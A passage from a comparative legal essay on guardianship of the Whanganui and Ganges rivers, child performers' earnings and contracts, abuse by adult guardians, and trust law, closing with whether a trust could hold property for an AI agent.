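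His argument about enforcement is weaker. He notes that the river's legal personality lets the office challenge administrative decisions in court and apply for a water conservation order, which protects a river's environmental or cultural value. The duty to give written reasons also helps, because a council that never mentioned the river's status would be easy to challenge. But the Act leaves the council's discretion intact, so it would be much harder to challenge a council that discussed the river's status at length and then approved the pipe.

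### What the office has done

The first two members took office in November 2017 at a ceremony before dawn. They were Dame Tariana Turia, a former leader of the Māori Party, and Turama Hawira, a tribal historian (Dudman, 2017, *History made in Whanganui as Te Pou Tupua inaugurated*). Their first task was to visit communities along the river and ask how the river's new status could best serve it.

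The work that followed was modest. The NZ Herald reported that the first tests of the Act were the removal of some power lines and a change to a cycle bridge. The electricity company Powerco had to tell the office how it would keep people safe while it removed lines that crossed the river, and the office had to work with the local hapū (sub-tribes). Gerrard Albert, who then chaired the iwi's trust, said this took a little longer than expected but ended well. The district council wanted to raise one end of the bridge by 800 millimetres because of climate change, and the office and hapū oversaw the change to the bridge's resource consent.

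Albert saw a real gain in having a local landowner in place of "an absent Crown". A company with a question about the riverbed could now talk to two people who knew the river. But neither project set the office against a powerful opponent, so they are little evidence of what the office would do if the government wanted something that harmed the river.

In 2021 Turia stepped down and Keria Ponga replaced her, according to RNZ's *Crown and iwi appoint new 'face and voice' of Whanganui River* (2021). In a joint statement carried in Scoop's *Appointment Of New Te Pou Tupua Welcomed*, the minister and the trust said that Ponga and Hawira would serve for three years. Under a 2022 amendment, members whose terms run out stay in office until the nominators reappoint or replace them, so a slow appointment does not leave the river without a representative. Sheena Maru, then the trust's chair, said in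 Waatea News' *Kaitiaki give voice to Whanganui awa* (2021) that having representatives was changing how people saw the river. Her trust provides the office's administrative support, so she was not a neutral judge, but people who deal with the river every day would also be the first to notice a change in attitude.

Other bodies do much of the practical work. The Department of Conservation's *Mouri Tūroa* (2025) describes a four-year project to reduce soil erosion, improve water quality and restore wildlife along the river. The iwi's trust ran it with money from a government jobs programme. The strategy group has finished its plan for the river, according to The Revelator. Councils must have particular regard to the plan but decide for themselves whether to adopt it.

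Simon (2026) makes a more basic objection in *The limits of legal personhood*, arguing that the Act celebrates Māori ideas about the river while the state keeps the power to decide, and that the river can speak only through state-approved human proxies. He wants Māori authority over land and water, which a better-funded office would not provide. Much of the Act supports his account of who holds power. The Crown nominates one of the office's two members, conservation officials still run the parks, and councils still allocate the water. His complaint about human proxies is less persuasive. A river under full Māori authority would also need people to speak for it, so the disagreement is over who should choose them.

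### Three officials as parents of the Ganges

According to UNEP, the Indian case began when a resident, Mohd Salim, complained that the states of Uttar Pradesh and Uttarakhand had failed to set up a management board for the Ganges. *Indian Court Recognizes Rivers as Legal Entities* (Narain 2017) traces the case to illegal building on government land, on which the High Court had already ruled in December 2016. In March 2017, Justices Rajiv Sharma and Alok Singh went much further and declared the Ganges and Yamuna legal persons. They relied on cases that treat Hindu idols as legal persons, noted that both rivers are sacred to Hindus, and, according to Firstpost, cited the Whanganui.

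The idol cases were an awkward basis for the Ganges order because they had dealt with donated land that needed an owner. The order made the Ganges an owner, but nobody had given the river an endowment, so it had no property and its representative had no fund.

The judges placed three officials *in loco parentis* (in the position of a parent). They were the director of Namami Gange (the national programme to clean up the Ganges), the chief secretary of Uttarakhand (the state's most senior civil servant) and its advocate general (the state's chief lawyer). Bar and Bench reported that the advocate general was to represent the rivers in all legal proceedings about their protection.

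Choosing officials was practical because they already had staff, budgets and the authority to give orders, whereas a private guardian would have had to raise money before testing the water. But the petitioner had complained that governments neglected the river, and two of the three officials appointed to act as its parents worked for one of those governments. If the Ganges had a claim against Uttarakhand for allowing illegal mining, the advocate general would have had to bring the case for the river and defend the state against it.

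The conflict appeared almost at once, when Uttarakhand, whose officials were supposed to protect the rivers' new status, appealed to the Supreme Court of India to remove it. The court's *Office Report of Fresh Cases* (2017) lists the state as the lead petitioner, against Mohd Salim.

### Flood damage and state borders

Even so, Uttarakhand's objections were serious. ANI's *SC stays Uttarakhand HC order giving 'human status' to Ganga* (2017) reported that the state asked whether the families of people killed in a flood could sue the chief secretary, and whether the state would have to pay. Floods in the Himalayan foothills can kill thousands, so the sums might be enormous.

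The chief secretary arguably had little to fear, because a guardian does not ordinarily owe a ward's debts and a flood after heavy rain is not in itself negligence. But the High Court had given the rivers a person's liabilities without explaining who would meet them, and a lawyer for the victims could have argued that a "parent" who failed to maintain the embankments was personally at fault. New Zealand's Parliament had addressed this risk to individuals in section 21. Victims could still go unpaid, though, because the Whanganui's office may not have the money either.

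The other objection was that both rivers flow out of Uttarakhand into other states. India Water Portal's *Uttarakhand against living person status to rivers* reported that the state relied on this when it asked for the stay. Uttarakhand's chief secretary has no authority over a tannery in Kanpur, hundreds of kilometres downstream in Uttar Pradesh, even if it pollutes the same river. According to SCC Online, the state argued that policy for such rivers was a matter for the central government. The Whanganui avoids this problem because it lies wholly within New Zealand, whose parliament can bind every council along its banks.

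While the order lasted, the High Court's description of the rivers as living persons led somebody to report to the police that the Ganges had been murdered, on the ground that pollution had killed parts of it. Right Now, which described the complaint, expressed the hope that the Supreme Court would follow New Zealand and give the rivers legal personality without treating them as human beings.

On 7 July 2017 Chief Justice J. S. Khehar and Justice D. Y. Chandrachud stayed the order, suspending it until the court could decide the appeal. They gave no reasons. Krishna (2017), in *Aren't Rivers Juristic, Legal Persons And Living Entities?*, notes that the stay order was a single sentence. The Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *India Supreme Court Case* lists the ruling as "overturned" by the Supreme Court, but a stay does not overturn a ruling. The court does not appear to have decided the appeal,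 so nobody has been able to use the two rivers' legal status for more than nine years.

### What makes a river's guardian effective

*Creating legal rights for rivers* (O'Donnell and Talbot-Jones, 2018) compared the Whanganui and the Ganges with an Australian case and concluded that legal personality could be useful for managing rivers if the new rights have enough force and effect. Two conditions for this are a guardian who is independent of the government and money to act with. The Uttarakhand order plainly failed the first condition and made no provision for funding. The Whanganui office does better on both, since no single minister can dismiss a member and the fund produces some income, although the Crown supplied the money and nominates half the members.

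The Australian case suggests that a river's representative may also need to own the right asset. The Victorian Environmental Water Holder is a public body that owns rights to water in the state's reservoirs and releases it to keep rivers healthy. No river had to become a legal person for this to work. If a river is running dry, the Water Holder can release water, while the Whanganui's office can only try to persuade the council. For that problem, owning water seems to matter more than having legal personality.

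Later research has turned from the idea of personhood to how it works day to day. In *Beyond legal personhood for the Whanganui River*, Cribb, Macpherson and Borchgrevink (2024) point out that little of the writing on the Act explains what it has changed in practice. They studied the rebuilding of Whanganui's port and the work of the strategy group. Both depend on iwi, councils and other bodies working together, and Parliament could have set up the strategy group without making the river a person. It is harder to tell whether the councils and companies would have cooperated as readily if the river had no legal standing of its own.

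Cooperation of this kind also depends on public agencies meeting their settlement obligations. RNZ's *Iwi-Crown relations on the line after scathing audit* (2025) reports that New Zealand's Auditor-General found that year that every agency in an audit of Treaty settlements had struggled to meet at least some of its obligations. The audit covered Treaty settlements generally, so it is only indirect evidence about the Whanganui, but the river's office relies on the same sort of agencies to give its values weight.

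It is still uncertain whether guardians make rivers cleaner. Choi notes in *Reimagining riverine rights* that researchers have paid little attention to how these arrangements affect ecological protection, and compares the Whanganui with the Turag in Bangladesh and the Yarra in Australia. Even with good measurements, it would be hard to separate the effect of a guardian from that of a restoration project. If the Whanganui carries less silt in ten years, that may owe more to the trees that the iwi's trust planted on eroding hillsides than to the two people who speak for the river.

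## Children: who controls a child's earnings and contracts

Unlike a river, a child can sign a contract or damage a neighbour's property, so the rules for children cover liabilities as well as assets. A child can also earn a fortune by performing, which makes a child star's fund a closer comparison than a river's for the wallet of a popular AI account. Once grown up, a child can demand to know how the money was managed, whereas a deity never can, because it is a perpetual minor. California's rules are unusually detailed because its film studios have paid some children far more than their parents earned.

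### Jackie Coogan's missing fortune

Jackie Coogan was six when he appeared with Charlie Chaplin in *The Kid* (1921), and he soon became one of the best-paid actors in Hollywood. Newspapers later put his childhood earnings at up to $4 million. His mother swore the figure was $1.3 million, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Coogan Suit* (1938). The money had gone through Jackie Coogan Productions, a company whose shares belonged to his parents and not to him.

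Coogan said that he lived on an allowance of $6.25 a week until he turned 21 in October 1935. Time's *Cinema* reported that he received $1,000 the day before that birthday, and that the next day his mother told him he had never owned a cent of the rest. His father had died in a car crash in May 1935. His mother later married Arthur Bernstein, the family's business manager, and in 1938 Coogan sued them both for an account of the money.

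By the time they settled in 1939, only about $250,000 remained, according to TCM's *Jackie Coogan*, and Coogan got part of it. *More Than Pocket Money* (Rogers, 2022), a history of child actor laws for the Library of Congress, puts his share at $126,000 after legal fees. Coogan himself put it at $35,000, according to the Wisconsin State Law Library's *The Coogan Act* (2018). Even if his mother's figure for the earnings and the higher figure for his share are both right, he recovered less than a tenth of what he had earned.

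Bernstein was largely right about the law when he told reporters that every dollar a child earned before 21 belonged to the parents. *Enslavement in the Twentieth Century* (Barnett and Spradlin, 1978) traces the rule to the common law, which gave a father his child's earnings in return for supporting the child. California's Civil Code gave the same right to both parents. In a 1921 case, a father had spent most of his son's $5,600 in wages on property for himself. The court held that the son had no share in the property because the father had never expressly agreed to give him one.

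An agreement of that kind was therefore Coogan's best hope. Papers Past's *The Story Of That Coogan Lawsuit*, a 1938 newspaper article, reports that he found court documents from 1923. His lawyer said they proved that his parents had meant to set up a trust fund for him. His mother testified that nobody had ever promised him anything.

The rule covered only what a child earned. If Coogan had inherited $4 million, his parents would have had no right to spend it on themselves, and they would have needed a court's authority even to manage it. Perhaps nobody had thought wages needed the same protection, since a boy who delivered groceries was unlikely to earn more than his parents spent on feeding him.

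### From the 1939 act to the 15 per cent rule

In April 1938, Emmet Wilson, the judge in Coogan's case, announced that he would approve minors' film contracts only if the studio paid half the child's earnings directly into a trust (Jarrett, 2022, *The Cinema Century*). The 1939 statute, soon known as the Coogan Act, was weaker because it allowed, but did not require, a judge who approved a child's contract to order up to half of the net earnings into a trust or savings plan.

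"Net" meant what remained after taxes, agents' and lawyers' fees, and the child's own upkeep and schooling. Suppose a girl earned $100,000 and these costs came to $70,000. The judge could protect at most $15,000 of the remaining $30,000. If her parents made the contract themselves, or nobody took it to court, the act protected none of her earnings. Barnett and Spradlin add that there was no specific penalty for ignoring the judge's order.

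Most child actors' contracts eventually fell outside the act. By 1999 as few as 5 per cent of child actors worked under court-approved contracts, according to one count in the Los Angeles Times article *Bill Would Protect Child Stars' Earnings*. Child actors by then mostly took short freelance jobs, and studios sought court approval only when they feared losing a star.

Since 2000, California has required the employer to set aside 15 per cent of a child performer's gross earnings, whether or not a court has approved the contract. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, exempts extras and generally gives the employer 15 business days after receiving the trust account details to pay in the money. Nixon Peabody's *How Coogan's Law and the Child Content Creator Rights Act affect young* (2024) explains that neither the child nor the family can withdraw the money until the child turns 18 unless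 a court allows it. The firm lists New York, Illinois, Louisiana and New Mexico as the other states that require such accounts.

The girl who earned $100,000 now gets $15,000 in trust, however much her family spends. Under the old act, a generous judge could have set aside more if her costs were low, but her trust money no longer depends on the judge's generosity. Her parents also never handle the 15 per cent. If they don't send the employer the account details within 180 days, the employer pays the money to the Actors' Fund of America, a charity, which becomes the trustee.

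The other 85 per cent is less secure. Public.Law's *Family Code section 771* calls a young performer's earnings the child's "sole legal property", but her parents control this share as fiduciaries and must use it to pay the taxes and professional fees on her work. If they waste it, she can sue them, but like Coogan she may find they have nothing left.

Even the protected account depends on people doing their jobs. A parent is normally the trustee, and the employer has no duty to monitor the money after depositing it. Courthouse News' *Child Actors Sue Bank of America* reported a class action by young performers who alleged that the bank had let people withdraw money from such accounts.

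California has since extended its protection to online work. *Senate Bill No. 764* (LegiScan, 2024) requires video bloggers to pay minors who feature in their content. But parents are still entitled to a child's earnings from ordinary jobs, such as stacking supermarket shelves, under *Family Code section 7500* (Public.Law).

### Contracts that only one side can cancel

A minor in California can make most contracts, but can cancel ("disaffirm") them before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. The adult on the other side has no matching right.

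Suppose a 16-year-old buys a $3,000 camera, paying $500 now and promising the rest over a year. A week later she drops it in the sea and cancels the contract. The shop loses the $2,500 she still owed and may have to refund the $500. The Supreme Court of California explained in *Burnand v. Irigoyen* (1947) that someone who made a contract before 18 could cancel it without returning what she had received. If the camera had doubled in price, the shop could not have demanded it back.

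A careful shop will therefore ask her father to sign too. If he promises to pay no matter what she does, the shop can collect the $2,500 from him.

There is an exception for necessaries, the things a person needs to live. FindLaw's *California Code, Family Code* sets out three conditions, all of which must be met:

- The contract is to pay a reasonable price for things necessary to support the minor or the minor's family.
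- The minor or the family has actually received them.
- When the minor made the contract, no parent or guardian able to provide for the minor or the family was caring for the minor.

The exception protects minors as well as sellers. Without it, a landlord would be foolish to rent a room to a 17-year-old living alone, because the tenant could stay for six months and then refuse to pay.

*Berg v. Traylor*, a 2007 California Court of Appeal decision, shows how much money can depend on an adult's signature. In 1999 Meshiel Traylor hired Sharyn Berg to manage her ten-year-old son, Craig, for three years in return for 15 per cent of his earnings. Traylor signed the contract and wrote Craig's name on it. She agreed to owe the commission even if Craig cancelled. In 2001 he won a recurring part in the television comedy *Malcolm in the Middle*. About three months later, his mother dismissed Berg, saying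 they could no longer afford her.

An arbitrator awarded Berg about $174,000 for commissions, loans and costs, plus $405,000 for future earnings. The court rejected Berg's argument that the contract was for necessaries. Earlier courts had counted lodging and even lawyers' fees as necessaries, but this court did not count help with an acting career, and nothing showed that Craig's mother had been unable to support the family. Craig could cancel the contract and owed nothing, but his mother remained liable for the award.

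A parent's signature is less useful to a film studio. If a child leaves for a rival after the studio has made him famous, his parent may be able to pay damages but cannot perform in his place. Studios wanted contracts that bound the child, and in 1927 California let courts approve such contracts. Once a court had approved a contract, the minor could not cancel it.

In *Warner Bros. Pictures v. Brodel* (1948), the Supreme Court of California considered how long a court's approval of a minor's contract lasts. Joan Brodel, an actress, was 17 when she signed with Warner for a year at $600 a week. A court approved the contract, including Warner's option to extend it year by year at rising pay. When she came of age in 1946, Warner extended it again, and Brodel cancelled and signed with other producers. The statute said that "a minor" could not cancel, but she was an adult by then.

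The court held that she was still bound. Justice Traynor reasoned that a right to cancel at 21 would only postpone the studio's uncertainty, and that studios unable to rely on such contracts would offer children worse terms. Justice Shenk dissented because he believed the legislature's original words did not go that far.

Traynor's argument depends on the judge examining the contract carefully before approving it. He said a judge could consider the child's finances, education and prospects. Rogers points out that the 1927 law set no standard for contracts, so a studio only had to find a judge willing to approve one. Both are probably right, since a conscientious judge had enough power to protect a child, but the statute did little to help a child whose judge approved contracts without much thought.

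### Three kinds of guardian

A child's guardianship can be divided among different guardians. A guardian of the person decides matters like where the child lives and what medical treatment she receives. A guardian of the estate, called a conservator in some states, manages her property. A guardian ad litem (Latin for "for the lawsuit") represents her in one case, much as a next friend did for the deity at Ayodhya. An orphan might live with her aunt while a bank manages the house she inherited and a lawyer conducts her claim over the crash that killed her parents.

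A parent often conducts a child's lawsuit, which works well if they want the same result. In *Berg*, the interests of Craig and his mother conflicted. If he cancelled the contract, she would have to pay Berg alone, so she had a reason to keep him bound. Yet the same lawyers represented them both. After the arbitration, she agreed to a court order giving Berg $50,000 and half of Craig's pay from the programme until the award was paid. She signed an authorisation for the $50,000 as Craig's legal guardian.

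The Court of Appeal called it "nothing short of stunning" that no lawyer, arbitrator or judge had asked for an independent guardian ad litem for Craig. Because he had never had one, he could reject the award even though the deadline for challenging it had passed. The other side therefore has good reason to raise a conflict of interest, since an unrepresented child may later be able to undo an award.

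Settlements raise the same problem. Lawyers call a settlement of a child's claim a "minor's compromise", and it goes to a judge for approval (Cowan and Futernick, 2022, *Minor's Compromises and Possible Changes to Guardian Ad Litem Statutes*). Suppose a driver injures a woman and her daughter, and his insurer offers $100,000 for both claims. Every dollar the mother accepts for the daughter is a dollar less for herself. Even a mother with no claim of her own may take a quick $20,000 because the rent is due, when her daughter will need $60,000 of treatment over the next ten years. The judge's approval also benefits the insurer, because it makes the settlement harder for the girl to reopen later.

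Under Justia's *California Family Code Sections 6600-6602* (2005), the court must also approve a contract to pay a lawyer for a minor's lawsuit, or the contract is void.

### When parents pay for a child's wrongs

At common law, a child is liable for the wrongs he or she commits, and a parent is not liable merely because he or she is the parent. California's code also makes minors liable, but they owe punitive damages only if they were capable of knowing that what they did was wrong. Courts usually judge a child's carelessness by what they would expect of a child of that age, so a four-year-old who knocks over a vase may owe nothing.

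A parent can be liable for their own fault. A father who leaves a loaded gun on the kitchen table has been careless, and perhaps a mother has too if she knows that her son throws stones at cars and does nothing about it. A parent is also liable for damage they tell a child to do and, as an employer, for damage the child does while working in the family business.

If none of this applies, a neighbour whose window was broken by a ten-year-old with no money can claim only against the child. Many American states have therefore passed statutes that make parents liable for damage their children cause deliberately, usually up to a fixed limit. California is one of them. It also makes the adult who signs a minor's application for a driving licence liable, within limits, for harm the minor causes while driving. Because driving is dangerous, the state normally requires an adult to accept this responsibility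 before the minor starts. Some other legal systems are stricter. In France, for example, parents can be liable without being at fault.

### What is known about guardians who steal

Adults who can no longer manage their affairs may also have guardians, and much of the evidence on how guardians behave comes from these cases. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates public programmes for Congress. Its report *Guardianships* (2010) examined 20 closed cases from 15 states and the District of Columbia, in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. In a Missouri case, the guardian, a former taxi driver, embezzled more than $640,000 from an 87-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease and spent some of it on a Hummer. County workers found the man living in the guardian's filthy basement.

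The courts failed to supervise the guardian after appointment in 12 of the 20 cases and had not screened the guardian adequately beforehand in six. GAO also invented two applicants for guardian certification, one with bad credit and the other using a dead person's Social Security number. The applicants obtained certification, or met the requirements for it, in all four states where they applied.

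These numbers don't measure how common abuse is. GAO chose only cases that had ended in a conviction or a finding of liability, and it favoured large losses and guardians with many victims. It also tested states that did not require fingerprint checks or long training courses. Dividing GAO's 158 victims by the 1.5 million American adults who may have guardians, a 2011 estimate cited by the National Center on Elder Abuse, gives about one in 9,500. This is not a rate of abuse, because GAO was not trying to count every victim and many thefts never reach a court.

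GAO's *Elder Abuse* (2016) concluded that the national extent of abuse by guardians was still unknown. Officials in the six states it studied could not provide reliable figures, and some courts lacked complete records of the ages of people under guardianship.

An older Associated Press survey is more useful in one respect, because its reporters chose their files at random. Kornicki (2026), in *In 1987, 67 reporters documented and proved guardianship is a failed system*, says they read 2,200 files from across the country. Nearly half lacked at least one of the guardian's annual accounts. This is decent evidence that courts in the 1980s were not checking how guardians handled the money. It doesn't show how much went missing, because honest guardians may have forgotten to file, and some of the accounts that were filed may have hidden theft.

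Theft is only part of the problem. *Broken trust* (2026) by Kornicki, who campaigns on guardianship, summarises an investigation by the news site CalMatters into a California conservator who hired her husband as her clients' lawyer and his company to provide their care. Across six cases, the couple brought in about $3 million between 2019 and 2025. When clients could no longer afford the care, the conservator moved them to cheaper homes and sold their houses, with the court's approval. A judge who approves each step may still miss how much of the money is going to one household.

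Reform has been piecemeal. A 2017 model law encourages courts to limit a guardian's powers to what the person needs and to monitor the guardian regularly, according to AARP's *Adult Guardianship*. Each state decides whether to adopt it. Kansas and Utah passed new laws in 2025, but the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* criticises Utah for weakening the right to a lawyer in some cases involving intellectual disability. A bill introduced in the US Senate in March 2026 would create national standards and require independent lawyers for people under guardianship, according to Congress.wiki's *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* (2026).

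Pennsylvania has tried something more practical. Its courts' tracking system now alerts the supervising court whenever a guardian appears in another court case. Kornicki's *The Truth About Training* (2026) reports that the system has identified hundreds of guardians, and criticizes the state's latest response, announced on 2 December 2026, for offering more training. The criticism is understandable, but the alerts include landlord-tenant disputes, so a guardian who triggers one has not necessarily stolen anything. To estimate how many guardians steal, the state could audit the accounts of a random sample of all guardians.

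## Trusts: owning property for someone else's benefit

A trustee owns property but must use it for another person, the beneficiary, whereas a guardian manages property that belongs to the child. Suppose a grandmother leaves a café and some shares to her friend Ruth, in trust for her grandson. Both are in Ruth's name and she decides when to sell them, but the profits are for the boy. The protected accounts of California's child actors work much the same way.

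In English law a trust cannot own anything, although people speak of "the trust" as if it owned the café. A trust is not a legal person, as the Privy Council explained in *Investec v Glenalla* (2018), a dispute over loans to the former trustees of a Jersey family trust. The trustees hold its assets and sign its contracts, and anyone with a claim has to sue them. They are not the beneficiaries' agents in law, because they must make decisions independently. In a Hindu endowment, by contrast, the idol owns the land and the shebait only manages it.

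Baeyaert lists trusts alongside the Whanganui River among the non-human entities that have gained legal standing. That is closer to American practice. The Privy Council quoted the American Law Institute, which publishes summaries of American law, as accepting that a trust is technically not an entity but finding it natural to speak of claims against a trust.

### Who pays a £100,000 debt

Suppose Ruth signs a £100,000 contract to refit the café when the trust fund is worth £150,000. The shares then crash, and by the time the builder sends his bill, the fund is worth £60,000.

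1. The builder claims the full £100,000 from Ruth, because she is the only person who owes it. It is no defence that she was acting as trustee and that he knew it.
2. Ruth looks to the fund for repayment. A trustee who takes on a debt properly has a right of indemnity, which means she can pay it out of the trust fund. This gives her £60,000.
3. She pays the other £40,000 out of her own savings.

The builder cannot seize the fund directly, even after he wins in court, because Ruth does not own it for her own benefit. If she is bankrupt, he can take over her right of indemnity and use it to collect the £60,000. Her credit card company cannot do this because it did not lend her money for the trust, so the trust achieves asset partitioning without a company.

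Ruth can limit her liability by signing the contract "as trustee only", a phrase that nineteenth-century courts accepted. The builder can then collect no more than the £60,000 in the fund. Signing "as trustee", without "only", is not enough.

The builder's claim on the fund also depends on how Ruth has treated it, because he can only use her right to draw on it. Suppose she once lent £70,000 of trust money to her brother, against the terms of the trust, and he never repaid it. She has to make good that loss, which reduces the £100,000 she could otherwise draw to £30,000. The builder can get no more than that from the fund, even though he knew nothing about the loan. If the refit was improper, perhaps because the grandmother's will forbade major works, Ruth has no indemnity and the builder can get nothing from the fund.

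| Situation | Builder gets from the fund | Builder gets from Ruth | Builder loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary contract, Ruth can pay | £60,000 | £40,000 | nothing |
| Ordinary contract, Ruth has no money | £60,000 | nothing | £40,000 |
| Ruth signs "as trustee only" | £60,000 | nothing | £40,000 |
| Ruth owes the fund £70,000 but can pay | £30,000 | £70,000 | nothing |
| Ruth signs "as trustee only" and owes the fund £70,000 | £30,000 | nothing | £70,000 |
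| Ruth signs "as trustee only" and the refit was improper | nothing | nothing | £100,000 |

A Jersey statute protects a trustee's own money whenever the other party knows she is acting as trustee, even if the contract has no special wording. According to Collas Crill's *Investec v Glenalla Tchenguiz Discretionary Trust*, a creditor there can be left unable to recover from either the fund or the trustee, as in the last row of the table.

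The Privy Council acknowledged that this could be hard on creditors, but thought that most could protect themselves. A lender can take a charge over the trust's assets or, as happened in *Investec*, get a personal guarantee from the main beneficiary. This reasoning is fair for banks, but a customer who slips on the café's wet floor has no chance to negotiate, so it matters more to her that English law makes Ruth personally liable.

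Ruth keeps her right of indemnity after she retires. In 2022 the Privy Council held that if a trust fund is too small to cover the claims of successive trustees, they share it in proportion to their claims, according to Buddle Findlay's *UK Privy Council Delivers Landmark Trust Law Judgment*. If the fund holds £60,000, and Ruth claims £100,000 and her successor claims £50,000, Ruth gets £40,000 and her successor gets £20,000.

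Unlike the Whanganui's office-holders, then, Ruth can lose her savings on a sensible contract because the stock market fell.

### The market lease of 1726

*Keech v Sandford* (1726) shows how strictly English law treats a trustee whose interests conflict with the beneficiary's. According to Casemine's *Keech v. Sandford*, a man who held a lease of the profits of a market left his estate to a trustee for a child. Before the lease ran out, the trustee asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, perhaps because a child could not be held to a tenant's promises. The trustee then took a new lease for himself.

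The trustee could prove that the landlord had refused to renew the lease for the child. In the judgment reproduced on judy.legal, the Lord Chancellor found no fraud but still ruled that the trustee should have let the lease run out. The trustee had to transfer the lease to the child and hand over the profits he had made since the renewal, though he was protected against the tenant's obligations under it. The Lord Chancellor admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease".

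He explained that if trustees could keep leases that landlords refused to renew for beneficiaries, few leases would be renewed for beneficiaries. The trustee does the negotiating, and a trustee who wants the lease may not argue very hard for the child. He might even hint to the landlord that an adult would make a better tenant. Neither the child nor a judge is likely to find out how the trustee negotiated, and a complete ban removes the need to.

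The modern rule also requires company directors and other fiduciaries to hand over any profit they make from their position unless the person they serve gives fully informed consent. A child cannot give that consent, so Keech's trustee had no easy way to get permission to keep the lease for himself.

One obvious criticism of the rule is that it can give the beneficiary a windfall. The landlord would never have given the child the lease, so the child lost nothing when the trustee bought it, yet the child got a profitable business. In *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), the UK Supreme Court considered whether to relax the rule. Several people had worked for a business that recovered assets for the family of a dead Georgian billionaire. They took the opportunity for themselves, resigned, and made about $179 million. They argued that a fiduciary should be able to keep any profit he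 could have made without breaching his duty, and that the existing rule was old-fashioned and sometimes too harsh.

All seven judges rejected the appeal. Lord Briggs, with three others, reasoned that the rule exists to deter fiduciaries from giving in to temptation, and that it works because they know they cannot keep the money. 4 New Square's *The no-profit rule and but-for causation* (2025) explains that the rule applies whether or not the principal could have made the profit or would have agreed to share it. A court can still let a fiduciary keep part of the profit for his work and skill, and here the trial judge had allowed 25 per cent, or roughly $45 million.

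*Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the Cambridge Law Journal, agrees with the result but criticises the size of this allowance as unpredictable. It disputes Lord Briggs's view that the uncertainty would add to the deterrent. It also describes a better case for reform, in which honest fiduciaries invest their own money and earn their principals a profit that the principals would not otherwise have made.

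The criticism is strongest for cases like that one, where experienced adults could have looked after themselves. It is weaker for a case like Keech's, because a child cannot supervise a trustee. Courts would also have to rely largely on the trustee's own evidence if the rule depended on what would have happened had the trustee behaved differently.

### Why somebody must be able to complain

A strict rule is of little use if nobody can enforce it. In *Morice v Bishop of Durham* (1804), a donor had left money for whatever objects of "benevolence and liberality" the bishop approved. The court held that this was not a valid trust, because the purposes were too vague and nobody could ask a judge to make the bishop carry them out. With nobody able to control how he spent the money, it would in effect have been his own.

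A trust therefore normally needs a beneficiary who can go to court. Charitable trusts are the main exception. A trust to feed the hungry has no named beneficiary, but the Attorney General can enforce it on the public's behalf. ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law* calls this view somewhat artificial, and enforcement does depend on a busy official noticing a problem.

Animals are a smaller exception. In *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842), a man had left £50 a year for the upkeep of his favourite black mare. The court allowed it because the person who would inherit any leftover money could complain if the mare's keeper misused the £50. Morris (2020), in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, repeats an objection to this reasoning. The heir will object if the keeper spends the money on himself, but has no reason to object if the keeper underfeeds the mare,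 because the heir inherits whatever is not spent.

In 1960 the English Court of Appeal described such trusts as "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant" and refused to extend the exception. American states have dealt with the problem by statute. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many of them have adopted, the owner can name someone to enforce a trust for a pet. If the owner does not, a court can appoint someone, and anyone interested in the animal's welfare can ask it to, much as Stone proposed for streams.

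In *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969), a borderline English case, a company had put land in trust as a sports ground, mainly for its employees. The employees did not own any share of the land, but the judge upheld the trust because they benefited from it directly enough to go to court if the trustees closed the ground. Morris thinks the decision was wrong, though judges still rely on it.

Some offshore jurisdictions let the settlor (the person who sets up the trust) appoint an enforcer, whose job is to make the trustee comply. The Cayman Islands' STAR trusts, named after the Special Trusts Alternative Regime, are an example. According to Chambers and Partners' *STAR Trusts*, they can serve people, purposes or both. Only the enforcer can sue to enforce the trust, so even a human beneficiary cannot, as Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) explains.

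Morris objects that this only moves the problem to the enforcer, who may be lazy or help the trustee steal the money. The settlor would then need a second enforcer to watch the first. A settlor who appoints himself as enforcer can also keep control of property that his creditors can no longer reach. Morris repeats another scholar's question about why a settlor who finds such a reliable enforcer wouldn't make him the trustee instead.

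Peedom (2025), in *STAR enforcer*, replies that recent Cayman cases show enforcers doing their job. One enforcer asked the court to order beneficiaries to pay costs because their conduct had run up large bills for the trust. This is decent evidence that some enforcers are active. But inactive enforcers are unlikely to appear in law reports, so we can't tell from these cases how many there are.

### Could a trust hold property for an AI agent?

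A programmer who wants his AI agent to have its own money could not make the agent the beneficiary of an ordinary trust, because it cannot own an interest in the property or ask a judge to protect one. He could name his sister as beneficiary and let the trustee spend the income on the agent's computing, but the trustee would then hold the money for his sister's benefit, and she could object to that spending.

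A charity could run an AI agent that translates medical leaflets for free, and the Attorney General could act if the trustees pocketed the donations. But the law would be protecting the patients' interest in the leaflets, so if a cheaper program translated them better, the trustees would have good reason to switch the AI agent off. Similarly, the tenants of a housing block could perhaps enforce a trust modelled on *Denley* that kept an AI agent running to handle their repairs, but they would do so to get the repairs done.

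The rules on trusts for animals do not cover AI agents, though they seem a closer parallel because an animal cannot sue either. The American statutes apply only to animals, and the English courts will not extend their exception to new cases. A trust for an animal also ends when the animal dies, but an AI agent's owner can copy it or replace the underlying model until nobody can tell whether the agent named in the deed still exists.

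A STAR trust seems the best fit. Its purpose could be to pay for the computing that a particular AI agent needs, which is much clearer than "benevolence and liberality". The enforcer could sue if the trustee stopped paying. At least one trustee must be a trust company with a Cayman licence, so outsiders would also have a sponsor to deal with. But only the enforcer could enforce the trust, and the programmer might well appoint himself or a friend.

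Outsiders would face a further problem if the AI agent held the private key to the trust's wallet. Suppose the agent promises to pay £100,000 for tokens, a purchase outside the trust's purpose. The seller would first have to show that the deal bound the trustee. Even then, the trustee would probably have no indemnity for an improper debt, so the seller could not be paid from the trust fund. A cautious trustee would also add "as trustee only" to every contract to limit its personal liability. A foundation, the form planned for the AI account Truth Terminal, is usually a legal person and can owe debts directly.

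The trustee would legally own the coins, but to stop a payment or obey a court order, it would need its own key and a way to revoke the AI agent's.

### Solum's artificial trustee

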